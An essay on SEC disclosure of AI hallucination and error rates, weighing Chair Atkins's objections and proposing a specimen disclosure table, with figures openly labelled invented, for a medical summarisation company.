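Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, opposed the committee's plan on the day of the vote. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he argued that existing rules already require companies to tell investors about anything material, including AI. By that argument, companies must already disclose an error rate that would matter to a reasonable investor, and a special rule would only add clutter by making them disclose one that wouldn't. Atkins urged the SEC to "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing'".

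That last phrase raises a concern about where such rules would stop. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026), Atkins warned that if each new technology brings new required items, "a morass of information can do more to obscure than to illuminate". Hester Peirce, another commissioner, questioned whether the SEC should force conformity on companies that use AI in different ways. Committee member John Gulliver objected that the plan would add requirements just as the SEC was trying to streamline them.

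In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026), Atkins also recalled supporting the 2005 rule that extended risk factors to annual reports. The commissioners expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Risk factors are now among the longest sections of the report. In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten them by requiring a summary whenever they exceed 15 pages, but many companies kept the long version and added the summary.

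Required disclosures can change what companies do as well as what they write. Atkins cites rules that make a company either have a particular committee or explain why it has none, and says that companies may set one up just to avoid looking deficient. Similarly, a rule on hallucination rates could lead a furniture maker with an internal chatbot to pay for a pointless test just to avoid writing "we have not measured this".

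These are good reasons not to require an error rate from every company that uses AI, but they are less persuasive for a company whose product depends on accuracy. The general materiality standard has produced one-word warnings such as Alphabet's "inaccuracies", and companies seldom improved these warnings after an incident. Atkins plausibly attributes this to companies writing risk factors largely as a defence against lawsuits.

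The SEC could ask for better information without a new rule. Strauss and colleagues report that SEC staff have consistently asked for more detail about AI in their letters to companies. When a company relies on accuracy to sell its product, the staff could ask whether managers track an error rate and, if so, why the filing omits it. That would apply the 2020 guidance on metrics to AI without adding questions for companies, such as a furniture maker, that don't rely on AI accuracy to sell their products.

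### Objections to publishing a rate

No common benchmark covers all products, so investors can't rank companies by the rates in their filings. They can still follow one company's rate from year to year if the method stays the same. The EU wants common benchmarks eventually, but many technical standards for high-risk AI are still in development.

Companies will also be tempted to lower their error rate without improving the product. Suppose a summariser makes errors in 1.0% of its summaries overall, but in 4% of those based on the longest tenth of patient records. If it stops accepting those records, its error rate falls to 0.67%, although it summarises the remaining records no better than before. A reader who also sees coverage fall from 100% to 90% would know to ask why. Publishing coverage, definitions and sampling rules makes the simplest tricks visible, but won't stop them all. An outside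 tester who draws the sample can prevent others, such as leaving out a hospital with unusually messy records.

Developers may replace a model several times between annual reports, so a reported rate can be out of date by the time investors read it. The FDA has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices by letting manufacturers get advance approval for a plan of future software changes. The plan includes a protocol for evaluating performance after each modification, according to National Law Review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the plan sets performance requirements for the changes and covers labelling or notification. An AI company could commit to repeating its test with every new model and publishing the result in the system card. The annual report would give the date of the latest test and the model version tested, and a quarterly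 report could cover any large change.

Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that the FDA has asked for public comment on how to measure devices' performance, so the agency hasn't solved the whole problem. But most figures in an annual report also go out of date within months, and investors still find them useful because each has a date.

Companies' fear of lawsuits is harder to answer. Investors' lawyers could try to disprove a precise error rate, and a patient harmed by a false summary could cite it as evidence that the company knew of the danger. As Chakravorti notes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

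A company can reduce the first danger by describing a test result instead of promising a level of performance. The statement "About 1.0% of the summaries in our September test contained an error" remains true even if the rate in the next test is 1.3%. The company needs to describe its safeguards just as carefully, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies whose claims about safeguards are inaccurate, as Merken and Scarcella point out. The second danger remains, but staying silent offers limited protection because a patient's lawyers can demand internal test results in court.

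Atkins has suggested protecting companies from liability for leaving out widely publicised events that would affect most businesses. That would shorten filings but wouldn't help a company that publishes its own error rate. Similar protection for rates measured in good faith, by a method the company discloses, would do more to encourage publication.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding error rates. An error rate doesn't reveal how a model works, customers can test the output themselves, and developers already publish many such rates in system cards. Some details deserve protection, including patients' records, customers' names and the test questions, because published questions could end up in the training data of later models. A company can describe how it chose the questions without publishing them.

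Many investors wouldn't know how to interpret an error rate of "1.0% of summaries". Atkins complains that existing rules on executive pay require a second disclosure to explain the first, and an error rate with a page of statistics could have the same problem. Companies should connect the rate to their business by saying how many errors reach customers in a year, what they have cost and whether customers have left. If a company can't make that connection, the rate probably isn't material and belongs only in technical documents.

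### A specimen disclosure

The company in this example is the medical summariser described earlier, with $200 million in revenue and 10 million summaries a year. All figures are invented. The right-hand column shows whether each item belongs in the SEC filing, the system card or both.

| Item | Specimen text (all figures invented) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Product and use | Our software drafts discharge summaries from hospital records, and clinicians must check each draft before signing it. We tested version 4.2, which runs on another company's model. | Both |
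| Error | A statement that the patient's record contradicts or does not support, made without any sign of doubt. We count omissions separately. | Both |
| Severity | An error is severe if it could change a patient's treatment when nobody corrects it, such as a wrong dose. | Both |
| Sample | We drew 5,000 requests at random from all customers' requests between July and September 2026. | Card |
| Coverage | The software produced 4,800 summaries (96%) and declined the other 200 requests. | Both |
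| Error rate, of summaries produced | About 1.0% contained at least one error (95% interval: 0.8% to 1.4%). About 0.2% contained a severe error (0.1% to 0.4%). | Both |
| Accuracy of the graders | Two clinicians compared each summary with the record. They caught 360 of 400 errors that we had planted, and we adjusted the rates for the errors they missed. A third clinician confirmed every error they reported. | Card |
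| Before safeguards | On the same requests, the software without our safeguards produced 4,980 summaries, and about 4.0% contained an error. | Both |
| Customers' own checks | In a trial at six hospitals, staff corrected 190 of 200 planted errors. Our error rates take no credit for these corrections. | Both |
| Change since last year | Last year's rate was 1.8%, at 97% coverage, by the same method. | Both |
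| Known incidents | Two hospitals told us that a false statement had led to wrong treatment. One ended its contract, worth $3 million a year, and one patient is suing us. | Filing |
| Who checked the figures | An outside laboratory drew the sample and reread 500 summaries. Our financial auditor did not review the results. | Both |

The clinicians found 45 faulty summaries. Since they caught 90% of the planted errors, the best estimate of the actual number is 50, or 1.0% of the 4,800 summaries. This adjustment assumes that planted errors are about as easy to spot as real ones. If real errors are harder to spot, the true rate is higher.

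An investor can combine these figures with the number of summaries the company produces. At 10 million a year, roughly 20,000 would contain a severe error, with a plausible range of about 10,000 to 40,000. If hospital staff correct 95% of these errors, about 1,000 a year would stay in patients' records. An analyst could use that number to estimate future claims, and a hospital could use it to decide how much time staff need to check summaries.

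The safeguards reduced the estimated number of faulty summaries from 200 to 50, but they also made the software decline 180 more requests. The number of summaries without an error therefore fell from 4,780 to 4,750, a loss most hospitals would gladly accept in exchange for 150 fewer faulty summaries.

A generic warning might read: "Our products use artificial intelligence, which may produce inaccurate or misleading output. This could harm our reputation, business and results." The company could have printed this unchanged in both years, although its error rate fell by more than 40%, and the furniture maker could print it too. The warning also presents harm as only a possibility, although in the specimen inaccurate output has already injured patients and lost the company a customer.

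A company of this size could afford the test. If each clinician needed ten minutes per summary, reading both sets of summaries twice would take about 3,300 hours. At $120 an hour, that is roughly $400,000, or 0.2% of revenue. A much smaller company could test fewer summaries and publish a wider interval.

### Filing or system card

A filing and a system card should use the same definitions and headline rates, because investors' lawyers will compare them. The filing should give investors enough information to judge the risk to the business. In the specimen, that means the rates, the coverage, the trend, the incidents and the dependence on another company's model. Incidents and their costs should appear mainly in the risk factors. A change in the rate that could affect revenue should appear in management's discussion, where the SEC's guidance on metrics applies.

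The card should contain the evidence behind the headline figures. Besides the sampling method and the test of the graders, it could show separate results for each hospital department, the effect of each safeguard and any errors the safeguards introduced. Few shareholders would read this, but a hospital's technical staff would need it, as would an analyst who doubted the headline rate. The company can also update a card on the day it changes its model.

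A company that keeps its method in the card is still responsible for checking it. If a rate in a filing is material, the company should consider, under the SEC's guidance, whether its internal controls ensure that the rate is accurate and consistent. At a minimum, someone outside the product team should be able to trace the published 1.0% back to the marked summaries.

### Developers and companies that use their models

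A developer that sells access to a model can't measure residual error for every customer, because it doesn't control their documents, safeguards or reviewers. It can measure error in its own consumer products with random samples of real conversations, as OpenAI has done for ChatGPT. A single error rate for all conversations would mostly reflect the most common questions, so the developer should report medical, legal and other high-stakes questions separately. For business customers, it should publish the results of closed-book and grounded tests in the system card and warn that their own error rates may be very different.

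The developer's filing should focus on errors that could affect its revenue. If large customers are leaving because of false output, or a new model makes more errors in real use than the old one, investors need to know that more than they need another benchmark score.

A company that uses a supplier's model needs to report how its own system performs, not the supplier's benchmark scores. The supplier's card is useful for choosing a model and deciding what to test. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a supplier can change its system without notifying the companies that use it. A company should therefore negotiate for advance notice and repeat its tests after each change. If it can't get notice, it should tell investors that the error rate could change without warning.

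Many companies that use AI shouldn't put any error rate in a filing. The furniture maker's losses from its chatbot are trivial, so it doesn't need to mention hallucinations at all. If it let the same chatbot quote prices to customers and had to honour the wrong ones, it would have a reason to measure the error rate, even if the rate hadn't changed. It would also have a reason to report the rate if the losses grew large enough.
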